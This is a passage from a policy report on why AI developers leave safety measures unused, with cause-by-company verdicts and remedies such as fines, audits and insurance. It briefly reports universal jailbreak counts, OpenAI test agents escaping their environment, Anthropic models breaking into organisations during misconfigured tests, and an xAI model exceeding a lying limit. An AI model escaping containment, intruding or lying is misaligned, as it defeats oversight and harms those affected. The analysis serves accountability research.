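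Haste probably contributed. If staff are always rushing to the next launch, they can easily skip checking a precaution that has never failed. Competition may therefore have weakened the routines at OpenAI and Anthropic without anyone deciding to drop a measure. The disclosures don't show how much haste contributed.

### Who can stop a release

Some weaknesses are built into a company's structure, and hiring more safety staff won't fix them. The most common are having no executive in charge of risk and no internal audit, both of which lowered governance scores in SaferAI's study.

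An AI developer needs someone senior, such as a risk officer, who can block a deployment. The Future of Life Institute couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives, and advised the company to appoint a risk officer and arrange an independent audit. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and the institute recommended removing that power. It also told OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before broad use, rather than afterwards. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so it had identified this weakness before the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI's systems.

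OpenAI has since moved safety closer to research. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported in July that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the departing head. xAI had a similar arrangement under Ba. The danger is that the person who must decide whether to delay a model also runs the teams that built it.

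There is a reasonable case for putting one executive in charge of both safety and model training. Safety staff in a separate department may see a model only when it is nearly finished, and researchers can ignore them. X's safety staff had trouble finding the right team at xAI to warn. A single executive who takes safety seriously can order changes during training, when they are easiest to make. But safety then depends entirely on that person's judgement, which makes an independent check more necessary. If Kim's account is accurate, xAI had no such check on Ba.

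An internal auditor can check whether a company does what its policy says without being an expert in machine learning. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, used xAI's own documents to show that the company broke its new policy with a release days later. The Midas Project concluded that OpenAI had left out the risk tiers it had promised for three models, according to Forlini. In both cases outsiders found the discrepancy by comparing published documents. An employee with the same documents and the authority to delay a launch could have raised it beforehand.

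## Which cause dominates at which developer

Gallagher sorts four companies by how they broke their safety commitments: OpenAI and Google evaded their own rules, xAI ignored them, and Anthropic changed them. He blames all four records on a competitive market in which companies write their own rules and judge their own compliance, and says that the people involved aren't negligent. This may explain the broken commitments, but it can't explain why some of these companies have much stronger safeguards than others, since all four work under the same system.

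When he announced the July 2026 results, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said that some developers had dealt with a large part of the problem and others hadn't, but he didn't say why (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

Any verdict on a particular company is therefore an inference, mostly from how the company behaved when its circumstances changed. High confidence means about a four-in-five chance that the named cause mattered most, and moderate confidence means about a two-in-three chance. Low confidence means only that the named cause fits the evidence somewhat better than the next most likely cause.

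### xAI

xAI published model cards late, had two or three people on its safety team for most of 2025, ran filters on only some of its products, and let Grok undress strangers. Weak safety organisation explains more of this than any other cause. The nearest rival is Elon Musk's dislike of censorship, which could explain why Grok refused so few requests for sexual images. But it gives nobody a reason to publish a model card six weeks late or to fill a safety framework with placeholders.

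FAR.AI's results also suggest that xAI wasn't testing its own safeguards. The testers tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on each model and found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. The attacks used only publicly documented techniques, so a company that routinely tried such attacks before a launch would probably have found some of these jailbreaks.

xAI may have a defensible reason for its patchy filters. When Grok 4.6 refuses dangerous biology requests, the refusal mostly comes from the model itself, while the other models LatchBio analysed relied overwhelmingly on separate moderation systems. xAI says it wants to help legitimate scientists as much as possible while minimising the risk, and that Grok 4.6 was the only system to score above 50% both at refusing disguised dangerous tasks and at completing routine ones. A company could reasonably prefer this design to a filter that blocks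 half of ordinary biology requests, but that wouldn't excuse xAI for publishing its cards late.

xAI's safeguards improved after it began to hire safety staff, which is what we would expect if weak organisation had held it back. But governments were investigating the company at the same time, so staff weren't the only thing that had changed. There are other small signs of a routine forming. After its coding model broke the company's own limit on lying, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49% on the same test, where the limit was 50%. That could be luck, or somebody may have started to look at the number before release. Confidence in weak organisation as the main cause is moderate. For the sexual images of adults, doctrine and the wish for more users are both better explanations, and either could have been enough.

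### Meta

Meta's clearest omission is parental controls on its chatbots, which staff requested and Mark Zuckerberg refused, according to the New Mexico court filing. The best-supported cause is the direct loss of users that controls would bring. Meta's staff had identified the problem and proposed a solution, so the company didn't lack the skill. Openness doesn't explain the omission, because the chatbots run on Meta's own servers. Competition is harder to rule out because teenagers can switch to another company's chatbot, though parents might have preferred one with controls.

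Zuckerberg may instead have disliked the restrictions on principle. The filing can't settle this, so confidence is only moderate.

The rest of Meta's record has no single obvious cause. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with a more detailed safety framework and with paying outsiders to find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. A company that dismissed the risk of catastrophe would be unlikely to pay for that. The institute also found that Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Protecting whistleblowers takes little computing power and delays no release. Leaders who resist it probably fear embarrassment, which is a kind of direct cost, though the decision rule doesn't describe it well. FAR.AI didn't include a Meta model in its July comparison,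 so there is less evidence about how well Meta's misuse filters work.

### Mistral

Mistral promised a safety framework at the Seoul summit but hadn't published one by July 2026. Disbelief in catastrophic risk is the most natural explanation, since its chief executive calls extreme risks science fiction and a safety framework mostly addresses those risks. Cost and competition don't explain this well, because writing a framework would cost little and wouldn't slow the company down.

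Weak organisation is the next most likely cause, and it better explains Mistral's F for current harms and its ineffective biology filter. Mistral is much smaller than Google or Meta, so it may not have enough people for this work.

Mistral may also have a framework that the public hasn't seen. In July 2025 it said it would sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks developers of the most capable models to write a framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. The code doesn't require them to publish it in full. If Mistral has complied, it has written a framework but not published it. Confidence that disbelief explains the missing framework is low, mainly because the only evidence is one executive's public statements.

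### DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba

These four companies all work under Chinese rules that require a lot of testing for political content and little for weapons or loss of control. But they differ in size, openness and what they have promised, so the evidence doesn't justify treating them as one group.

Alibaba is the best placed to do more. It already has safety staff, and the Future of Life Institute found that its models did better than expected on safety benchmarks. It also disclosed more than its peers about how its models misbehave, so it could write a safety framework if it wanted to. Perhaps its managers think catastrophe is very unlikely, or think that preventing it is the government's job. The institute's complaint about "complete passivity" supports the second explanation. In the decision rule, a company that leaves prevention to the government behaves as if *s*, the share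 of the loss that counts in its own calculation, were close to zero.

Z.ai also seemed to leave the matter to the state. It has taken some steps to reduce the dangers of using its models internally, but it has no clear channel for whistleblowers. Unlike Alibaba, Z.ai had promised a framework at Seoul, so deference to the government can't be the whole explanation. It may have made that promise without assigning anyone to carry it out. Confidence in these explanations is low for both companies.

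The evidence on DeepSeek is even weaker, because nothing public about its safety decisions is comparable to the court papers on OpenAI and Meta. Disbelief, deference to the state and a shortage of safety staff are all consistent with what is public, so the available evidence doesn't establish which one dominates.

Moonshot is the hardest to judge because the institute didn't grade it. Outside testers found weak safeguards on its Kimi models, but their results don't show why Moonshot released the models in that state. Naming a main cause at either DeepSeek or Moonshot would be a guess.

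### Google DeepMind

Google is the hard case because most of the usual explanations fail. It has more money than almost any other company. Four Google DeepMind staff, including co-founder Shane Legg, wrote in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) that AI at least as capable as people at most mental tasks could arrive within the coming years. Legg also leads a council meant to protect the company's work against extreme risks, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. In May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third frontier developer to adopt a safety framework, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google also does not oppose filters on principle, since it was already using them.

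Google's disclosure problems began when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. When TechCrunch asked about the delay, Tulsee Doshi, who led product for Gemini, said that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. But ordinary users could already try the model in the Gemini app. Doshi also said that Google was releasing models faster to keep up with the industry. Google published the card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release.

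Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) was short. In the May version, Google said it would publish a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available, which happened in June. People therefore used the model for almost three months before Google published the full account of its risks.

That August, TIME reported that the campaign group PauseAI had organised an open letter, signed by about 60 British parliamentarians, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google answered that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks. The Seoul text calls for companies to be open about how they carry out their promises but sets no deadline for a model card, so a late card isn't clearly a breach. The signatories could reply that information about a model's dangers is much less useful once millions of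 people are using it.

A similar dispute followed in February 2026 when, according to Gallagher, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends more time on difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises a fresh assessment after a material increase in performance, and the Midas Project asked where it was. A spokesperson said Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, whose assessment still applied, and later added that Google had done further tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. This is plausible, but the extra time Deep Think spends on each problem could explain some of the improvement.

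The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro also drew criticism. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger thezvi accepted that Google had run its dangerous-capability tests, but called it "rather unacceptable" to publish only a short summary of the results for a model that strong.

In July FAR.AI broke Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards cheaply. Google's documents from the months before suggest one explanation, that the company didn't think its models were dangerous enough to need the strongest protection. Its framework defines *critical capability levels*, the points at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that Gemini 3 Pro, the previous model, reached none of them. In hacking, it solved 11 of 12 hard challenges from an older set but none of the 13 newer ones from start to finish. In biology,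 its answers were mostly accurate but lacked the detail someone with modest resources would need, and they added little to what was already on the web.

This is the belief that catastrophe is possible, but not from this model. It is more respectable at Google than elsewhere because Google paid for the tests and published the results. It still has three problems as an explanation for the weak safeguards.

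Part of the reassurance came from a change in Google's framework. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for a while Google couldn't rule out that it had reached the critical level too. Google then revised the framework to focus on the harm that a model would probably cause in the real world. Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach the warning level under the revised framework, which may well be more accurate but was also more convenient for Google.

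The reassurance was also getting out of date. SecureBio reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first frontier model it had evaluated to outscore every human expert who took the Virology Capabilities Test. Google is right that an attacker needs more than the knowledge such a test measures. But Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards when they were unsure about their models, and a result like this should have made Google less sure about its own.

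Google said it was taking precautions against both weapons and hacking even though the model was below the critical levels, and that it judged its hacking measures to "substantially reduce the risk posed". It didn't say it had chosen light safeguards. ConductAtlas analysed the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro and reported that measures in both areas remained active, but FAR.AI found 18 universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks on that model. Google had therefore either overestimated its filters or not tried enough common attacks on them.

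The design of Google's filters hints at its priorities. When Kramár and colleagues set the threshold at which a probe flags a request, they gave the most weight to avoiding false alarms on harmless traffic. They also acknowledged that their methods did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. A company with a very popular product has good reason to avoid annoying its users, and these were reasonable choices for one layer of a larger system. But FAR.AI's attacks didn't adapt to the model's answers, so the difficulty of stopping adaptive attackers doesn't excuse the July result.

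Google's conduct changed with its next large model, Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026 and at first gave only to vetted cybersecurity specialists. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* quotes Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, saying that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach". According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, Google wanted to strengthen its safeguards against misuse and hidden instructions, its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and its isolated test environments before giving everyone access.

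General release came about two weeks later. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes three layers of protection against jailbreaks while the model is in use. One examines each request in the context of the conversation, another uses the model's internal components to detect dangerous requests that look harmless, and the third monitors the model's reasoning and can stop a conversation that turns dangerous. Google also disclosed more than before. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi counted 217 pages in the safety report, but he complained that Google was vague about the details of its safeguards and sometimes compared the new model with whichever older one made it look better.

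Google has clearly added defences, but it is unknown whether FAR.AI's method would still break them cheaply. Gray Swan's November figures for Gemini 4 Neon, another model in the series, are fairly good, but they measure the chance that one attempt succeeds, whereas FAR.AI counted reusable attacks. A model can do well on Gray Swan's measure and still do badly on FAR.AI's. Only 1.8% of FAR.AI's random attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro were universal jailbreaks, yet an attacker could still find one for a few hundred dollars.

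If the improvement is real, it came quickly. The new layers reached the public about eleven weeks after FAR.AI published its results, although Google may have been working on them for much longer. Disbelief, doctrine or a lack of skilled people would seldom disappear that fast, but priorities can change that quickly if managers decide that a launch has to wait for the filters.

Google's own explanation also fits the speed. In the passage that thezvi quotes, the company says it added safeguards because Argon was significantly more capable than earlier Gemini models. It could no longer rule out that the model was approaching the critical levels for hacking and biology. Google DeepMind (2025) had said that it applies safeguards before a model reaches those levels. On this account, Google's priorities had been sound, and it added protection because the danger had grown.

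Outsiders could separate the two explanations if they knew whether Google also strengthened the filters on Gemini 3.1 Pro after July. That model hadn't become more dangerous, so better filters on it would suggest that Google had neglected the old ones. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The disclosure record provides indirect evidence, because a model card takes the same effort whether or not the model is dangerous. Google published its reports late or kept them brief in 2025 and early 2026, when it was releasing models quickly, and a judgement about danger can't explain that.

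Release pressure is therefore the best-supported cause at Google. It combines two terms in the decision rule, the direct losses from delay and the ground lost to rivals during it. Weak governance probably made it worse. Doctrine, lack of skill and disbelief in catastrophic risk are not the main causes (high confidence). Release pressure explains the late and thin reports (moderate confidence) and the weak filters (low confidence), but Google's belief that the model was safe enough is a serious alternative explanation for the filters.

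### OpenAI

OpenAI has strong misuse safeguards, and its omissions are in other areas. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says that OpenAI's monitors cover every product that uses its frontier models and block answers that look unsafe. But OpenAI's record also includes a watermark that it built and didn't release, shortened testing, missing risk tiers and agents that escaped from their test environment.

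These omissions have different causes. OpenAI held back its text watermark partly because of competitive pressure, as it feared losing users to a rival without one. Doubt that the watermark would work explains the decision less well, because Google released one with the same weakness. Competition had no comparable role in the failure to check that test agents were isolated, since customers and rivals would see a watermark but not a test environment, and OpenAI believed the isolation was working. Weak routines best explain that failure, and haste probably contributed.

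An incident in February 2026 falls somewhere in between. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI classified as highly capable in hacking, and the company's framework seemed to require extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour in such a model. According to Gallagher, OpenAI released it while acknowledging that its safeguards might not appear to meet this requirement. The company said the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, including former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear.

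If a company can't measure an ability, it can't be confident that the ability is absent. OpenAI chose to release the model despite this doubt, which is what release pressure would lead it to do. A badly drafted rule could have led to the same dispute without any pressure, but OpenAI could then have applied the stricter reading until it rewrote the rule.

Competitive pressure is the best single explanation for why OpenAI leaves unused the safety measures that would delay a release or drive users away. Its call for binding national rules supports this explanation, but the months in 2026 when it slowed down voluntarily are some evidence against it. Confidence in this explanation is moderate. There is high confidence that weak routines explain the escape of its agents.

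### Anthropic

The most important safety measure that Anthropic leaves unused is its promise to pause, which it dropped in February 2026. Competition is the best-supported cause. Some of the evidence comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. He said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could have forced a slowdown while rivals kept building. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

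His account also matters for other companies. Competition can keep a safety measure unused by making it a commercial disadvantage, but it can also make people less willing to see the danger that would require the measure. To an outsider, the company would then seem to sincerely doubt that a particular model is dangerous, when its estimate of the danger is low partly because a high one would put it at such a disadvantage. This could have happened with Google's judgement about Gemini 3.1 Pro, although there is no direct evidence that it did.

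A less generous explanation is that Anthropic would have dropped the promise even without competition. Gallagher cites a July 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies as soon as they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for large training runs won't accept limits on their returns. Even a developer without rivals would face some of that pressure. One test would be whether Anthropic restored its promise after the other leading developers made an equally firm one, but they haven't made one. Anthropic's support for binding rules and its willingness to pay for strong filters suggest that it would accept more restraint if others did. For the pause, confidence is high that competition is the dominant cause.

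Competition for customers doesn't explain the misconfigured tests in which Anthropic's models broke into three organisations. As at OpenAI, nobody gains customers from a wrong setting, so weak routines are the better explanation.

### Company or measure

These verdicts suggest that the reason a safety measure goes unused often depends more on the measure than on the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals with different reputations, yet they left a pause or a watermark unused for much the same reason, and another shared reason explains why both failed to check their test environments. For these measures, it is more useful to know what a developer would give up by using them, and who would notice, than to know which developer is involved.

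Misuse filters and safety frameworks are cheap, yet companies vary widely in their use of them, so the explanation must be specific to each company. It may be a tiny safety team at xAI and a low estimate of the danger at Google.

Naming one dominant cause for a whole company is therefore reliable only when that cause affects most of what the company does. xAI comes closest, because its team is too small to run filters, write model cards and test for dangerous abilities at the same time. For the other developers, naming a single cause would hide differences that matter when choosing a remedy, so the table lists each developer's main omissions separately.

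| Developer | Measure left unused | Best-supported cause | Nearest rival | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Prompt model cards, filters on every product | Weak safety organisation | Anti-censorship doctrine | Moderate |
| xAI | Limits on sexual images of adults | Doctrine and the wish for more users, each perhaps sufficient | Weak safety organisation | Moderate |
| Meta | Parental controls on chatbots | Direct cost (lost users) | Dislike of restrictions | Moderate |
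| Mistral | Published safety framework | Disbelief in catastrophic risk | Weak safety organisation | Low |
| Alibaba | Published safety framework | Leaving catastrophe to the government | Disbelief in catastrophic risk | Low |
| Z.ai | Published safety framework | Leaving catastrophe to the government | Weak safety organisation | Low |
| DeepSeek | Published safety framework | Unknown | – | – |
| Moonshot | Strong safeguards before release | Unknown | – | – |
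| Google DeepMind | Prompt, detailed safety reports | Release pressure (delay and competition) | Weak governance | Moderate |
| Google DeepMind | Strong misuse filters on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Release pressure | Belief that this model wasn't dangerous enough | Low |
| OpenAI | Text watermark | Competitive pressure | Doubt that it works | Moderate |
| OpenAI | Checks on the isolation of test agents | Weak safety organisation (routines) | Haste caused by competition | High |
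| Anthropic | Unconditional promise to pause | Competitive pressure | Pressure from investors | High |
| Anthropic | Checks on test settings | Weak safety organisation (routines) | Haste caused by competition | Moderate |

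## Matching the remedy to the cause

A remedy works only if it changes what keeps the developer from using the safety measure. An alarming study won't sway a company that is already worried about the risk, nor will free software help if the company thinks filters are wrong. The table shows which term of the decision rule each remedy changes.

| Remedy | What it changes | Cause it addresses | What it leaves alone |
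|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and demonstrations of danger | Raises *p* | Disbelief | Competition, cost, doctrine, weak organisation |
| Independent testing of safeguards | Raises *e*, if the safeguard works | Doubt | Disbelief, competition, doctrine |
| Shared tools and cheaper methods | Lower *C* and add capacity | Direct cost, weak organisation | Disbelief, doctrine, a safety team without authority |
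| Liability | Raises *s* | Harm that falls on other people | Disbelief, weak organisation |
| Compulsory insurance | Raises *s*, and puts the insurer's estimate of *p* in place of the developer's | Harm that falls on other people, and some disbelief | Weak organisation |
| Verified agreement among rivals | Lowers *R* | Competition | Disbelief, doubt, cost, doctrine |
| Enforced common rule | Lowers *R* and adds a penalty for refusing | Competition, and other kinds of unwillingness if the penalty is large | Weak organisation |
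| Government procurement | Adds a reward for adopting | Doctrine, cost | Companies that don't sell to governments |

An agreement and an enforced rule both reduce competitive pressure, but only the rule comes with a penalty. If *F* is the fine and *d* the chance that a regulator detects the breach and imposes it, the developer adopts the measure when

s × p × L × e + d × F > C + R + V.

In the invented example, a developer that put the danger at 0.1% expected the measure to bring a benefit of $1 million and cost $5 million, even after its rivals had adopted it. Expected fines would have to add at least $4 million to make the measure worth adopting. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a single fine wouldn't be enough even if it were certain. The European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The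 EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with €1 billion in sales could therefore face a fine of €30 million, and a one-in-seven chance of paying it would be enough to make the measure worthwhile.

A large fine can make a safety measure worthwhile even for a developer that still thinks the danger is imaginary. If the developer lacks a team that knows how to build a classifier, the fine won't provide one, though it may give managers a reason to hire one.

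### What medicine found

Medical researchers have tested the idea that remedies should fit causes and found only modest benefits. Doctors often don't follow clinical guidelines, even ones they could easily look up. *Why don't physicians follow clinical practice guidelines?* (Cabana, Rand and colleagues, 1999) reviewed 76 articles containing 120 surveys on the subject. Some doctors hadn't heard of the guideline, and others disagreed with it. Some doubted that it would help patients or that they could carry it out, and others were held back by habit or by outside obstacles.

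Most of these barriers resemble causes in the decision rule. 58% of the surveys covered only one type of barrier, so the researchers couldn't discover whether another type mattered more. Anyone who studies AI companies only as competitors in a race has the same problem. Cabana and colleagues also warned that a barrier in one setting may be absent in another, so a remedy that works in one may fail in the other.

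Researchers have since run randomised trials of *tailored interventions*, in which they identify the barriers and then choose activities to address them. *Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice* (Baker, Camosso-Stefinovic and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 32 such trials for Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. In the 15 trials whose data the reviewers could pool, tailoring raised the odds that doctors followed the recommended practice by 56%, with a margin of error from 27% to 93%. If 60 patients in 100 would otherwise have received the recommended care, about 70 would receive it with tailoring.

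That is a worthwhile gain, but it's weak evidence that matching matters. Seven of the 15 trials compared a tailored programme with nothing, and in seven of the other eight, the comparison group received only the guidelines or educational material. Hardly any of the trials, therefore, compared a tailored programme with an equally intensive one aimed at the wrong barrier.

*Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice* (McHugh, Riordan and colleagues), Cochrane's February 2026 update, covers 79 studies and reaches much the same conclusion. Tailored strategies raised the odds of good practice by 49% compared with untailored ones and by 34% compared with no strategy. The first figure is probably higher because the two groups of trials differed in other ways, not because an untailored strategy is worse than doing nothing. Results also varied a lot from trial to trial.

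Careful tailoring had little overall effect in trials in five European countries, which Wensing (2017) describes in *The Tailored Implementation in Chronic Diseases (TICD) project*. Researchers had interviewed doctors and other informed people about the barriers before designing each programme. But new barriers emerged while the programmes were running, and the researchers could not change some of the known ones, such as how doctors were paid. Many doctors also used only the parts of the programme they wanted. Wensing suggests that managers' authority or strong financial incentives might have made them use more of it. *Cluster randomised trial of a tailored intervention*, which reports the English trial on obesity, similarly recommends trying remedies for time pressure, financial disincentives and administrative constraints.

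The medical evidence applies only partly to AI developers. Most of the tailored programmes consisted of training, educational material and feedback, so their results are little guide to the effects of fines or market bans. Doctors also have less reason to hide their motives than AI companies do, and researchers could interview them. The diagnosis is less certain for AI developers, and there are too few companies for a randomised trial. As in medicine, even a well-informed diagnosis will probably miss things, so whoever applies a remedy should keep checking whether it works. Wensing's experience also suggests that gentle remedies fail when the real barrier is money or authority, as it seems to be at several AI companies.

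### What Europe's rules have done

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how they can comply. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and, for the most advanced models, safety and security. A company that doesn't sign the Code has to demonstrate compliance another way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

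The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list. xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying it "supports AI safety" (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*). Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

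Signing has been a poor guide to a company's safety record. A year later Mistral, which signed everything, came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, and xAI also got an F. Meta, which signed nothing, finished ahead of both. Meta did later join a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*. Google had joined a few days earlier, and the Act was about to make marking such content compulsory for everyone, so joining required little extra of Meta.

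The Commission couldn't enforce the duties on general-purpose models for the first year. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of these models, describes supervision in that period as very cooperative. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that developers of some of the most advanced models received requests about safety, security and outside evaluation. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data and had stayed away from informal talks with the AI Office.

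Those 30 companies are evidence that a common rule, without enforcement, is not enough to make companies comply. The duty to write a summary had existed for a year, and writing one costs little. Some may have had a valid excuse, since the Act gives models already on the market in August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

After the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said in September that Brussels could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over particular incidents. By late November it was still gathering information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

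Uuk also summarises an open letter from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. If they are right, the chance of detection, *d*, could be low even though the fines are high.

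### American laws and the White House accord

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. New York's RAISE Act imposes broadly similar duties from January 2027, so nobody can yet judge its effect. Its fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million. Both laws leave the content of the framework largely to the company. An Illinois law on audits could help with this weakness, since an auditor can compare a company's framework with what its staff do.

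The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) and *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) both describe the accord as self-policing.

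The accord does cover governance, where SaferAI found the widest gap between companies and their best peer. A board committee doesn't slow products down or drive away customers, so a promise might be enough for a company that had just never got round to appointing one. A promise can do much less to secure a pause, because a company that pauses loses ground to any rivals that break their promises. The earlier White House commitments are a discouraging precedent, because companies showed that they had met only about half of the indicators on average. The new accord also leaves out Mistral and every Chinese developer.

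### Paper and practice at xAI and Meta

Several safety documents appeared soon after a legal deadline. xAI published its full framework in August 2025, the month the EU's duties began and a few weeks after xAI signed the safety chapter. It also released the overdue model card for Grok 4 that month. Meta had a framework in February 2025, before either law applied to it, but the more detailed version that the Future of Life Institute credited in July 2026 appeared after SB 53 took effect.

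The timing fits a legal explanation but doesn't prove it. xAI had promised a full framework at the Seoul summit and was already late. Meta released Muse Spark, its first closed flagship model, in April 2026, and a company that sells access to a model has commercial reasons to describe how it manages the model's risks.

xAI soon broke its new framework's limit on lying, and it published the model card for Grok 4.20 weeks late, although SB 53 was by then in force. Whether the delay broke the law depends on details such as whether Grok 4.20 counted as a new or substantially modified frontier model. The delay was much shorter for Grok 4.5. The law may have helped, but so may xAI's new safety staff.

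There is less evidence about Meta. It changed its practice by paying outsiders who find dangerous flaws, but SB 53 doesn't require those payments. No law required Meta to publish enough about its misuse filters for outsiders to tell whether the filters improved along with the framework.

The clearest change in conduct came where the law prohibited a particular result. In Britain, SpaceXAI stopped Grok from generating images that undress real people while regulators were investigating, and it was slower to act where such images were legal. Nothing suggests that Elon Musk had changed his mind about censorship. The EU's ban on nudifier systems, which took effect on 2 December 2026, also prohibits a particular result. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A regulator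 can check compliance with such a ban by asking the product for a forbidden picture, whereas checking a duty to manage risk responsibly requires access to the company.

### Audits

An audit can supply that access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts see confidential material such as training records, allocations of computing power and interviews with staff. The auditors would check a company's claims against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally. The attack on Hugging Face began with internal use, and a test of the finished product wouldn't have revealed the danger.

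The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for every frontier developer and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones, and say that nobody can yet carry out audits at the third or fourth level.

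Audits could help with several causes. They give a doubtful developer better evidence about its safeguards and show a disorganised one which jobs nobody is doing. They also let rivals verify that each is keeping an agreement, which raises the trust that an assurance game requires. But an auditor who can only report cannot make a company act on the findings.

Audits can also turn into box-ticking, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, because an auditor whom the company pays and can replace has a reason to be lenient. The group therefore wants limits on staff moving between audit firms and AI companies, standard contracts that stop companies from picking a lenient auditor, and a public body to supervise the auditors. It also suggests that governments require audits of suppliers, especially in health and defence, to give companies a reason to accept them. Many of the 48 co-authors work for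 organisations that assess AI systems or would like to, so they have a stake in the proposal, but they also know the practical obstacles better than most people.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for harm to others, but only up to what it owns. The filter in the earlier example halves a 0.1% yearly risk of a $100 billion disaster, which makes it worth $50 million a year to society. Even if courts held a developer worth $20 billion liable for all the damage, it could lose only $20 billion, so the filter would be worth only $10 million a year to it. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*. The effect of liability also depends on the developer's own estimate of the danger, since a developer that thinks disaster is impossible expects never to pay.

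Compulsory insurance could address both problems. If the developer had to buy cover for the whole $100 billion, a premium that matched the risk would be $100 million a year without the filter and $50 million with it. Running the filter would save the developer $50 million a year in premiums, whatever its managers believed, because the insurer sets the price.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains how insurers have sometimes acted as private regulators in other industries. They have audited customers, enforced safety codes, paid for research and lobbied for stricter laws. Some failed in this role by charging too little in order to win business, and others by encouraging customers to comply superficially or hide information that might be used against them in court. Insurance also creates *moral hazard*, meaning that an insured company has less reason to be careful. Insurance reduces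 harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh that effect.

For frontier AI, the article recommends a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, with one specialised insurer covering the few largest developers. Ideally the developers would own the insurer jointly, so that each had a reason to watch the others. The proposal would bar a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Cristian Trout, who wrote the article, doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without government action. He works for a company that insures AI, although he says it didn't fund the research.

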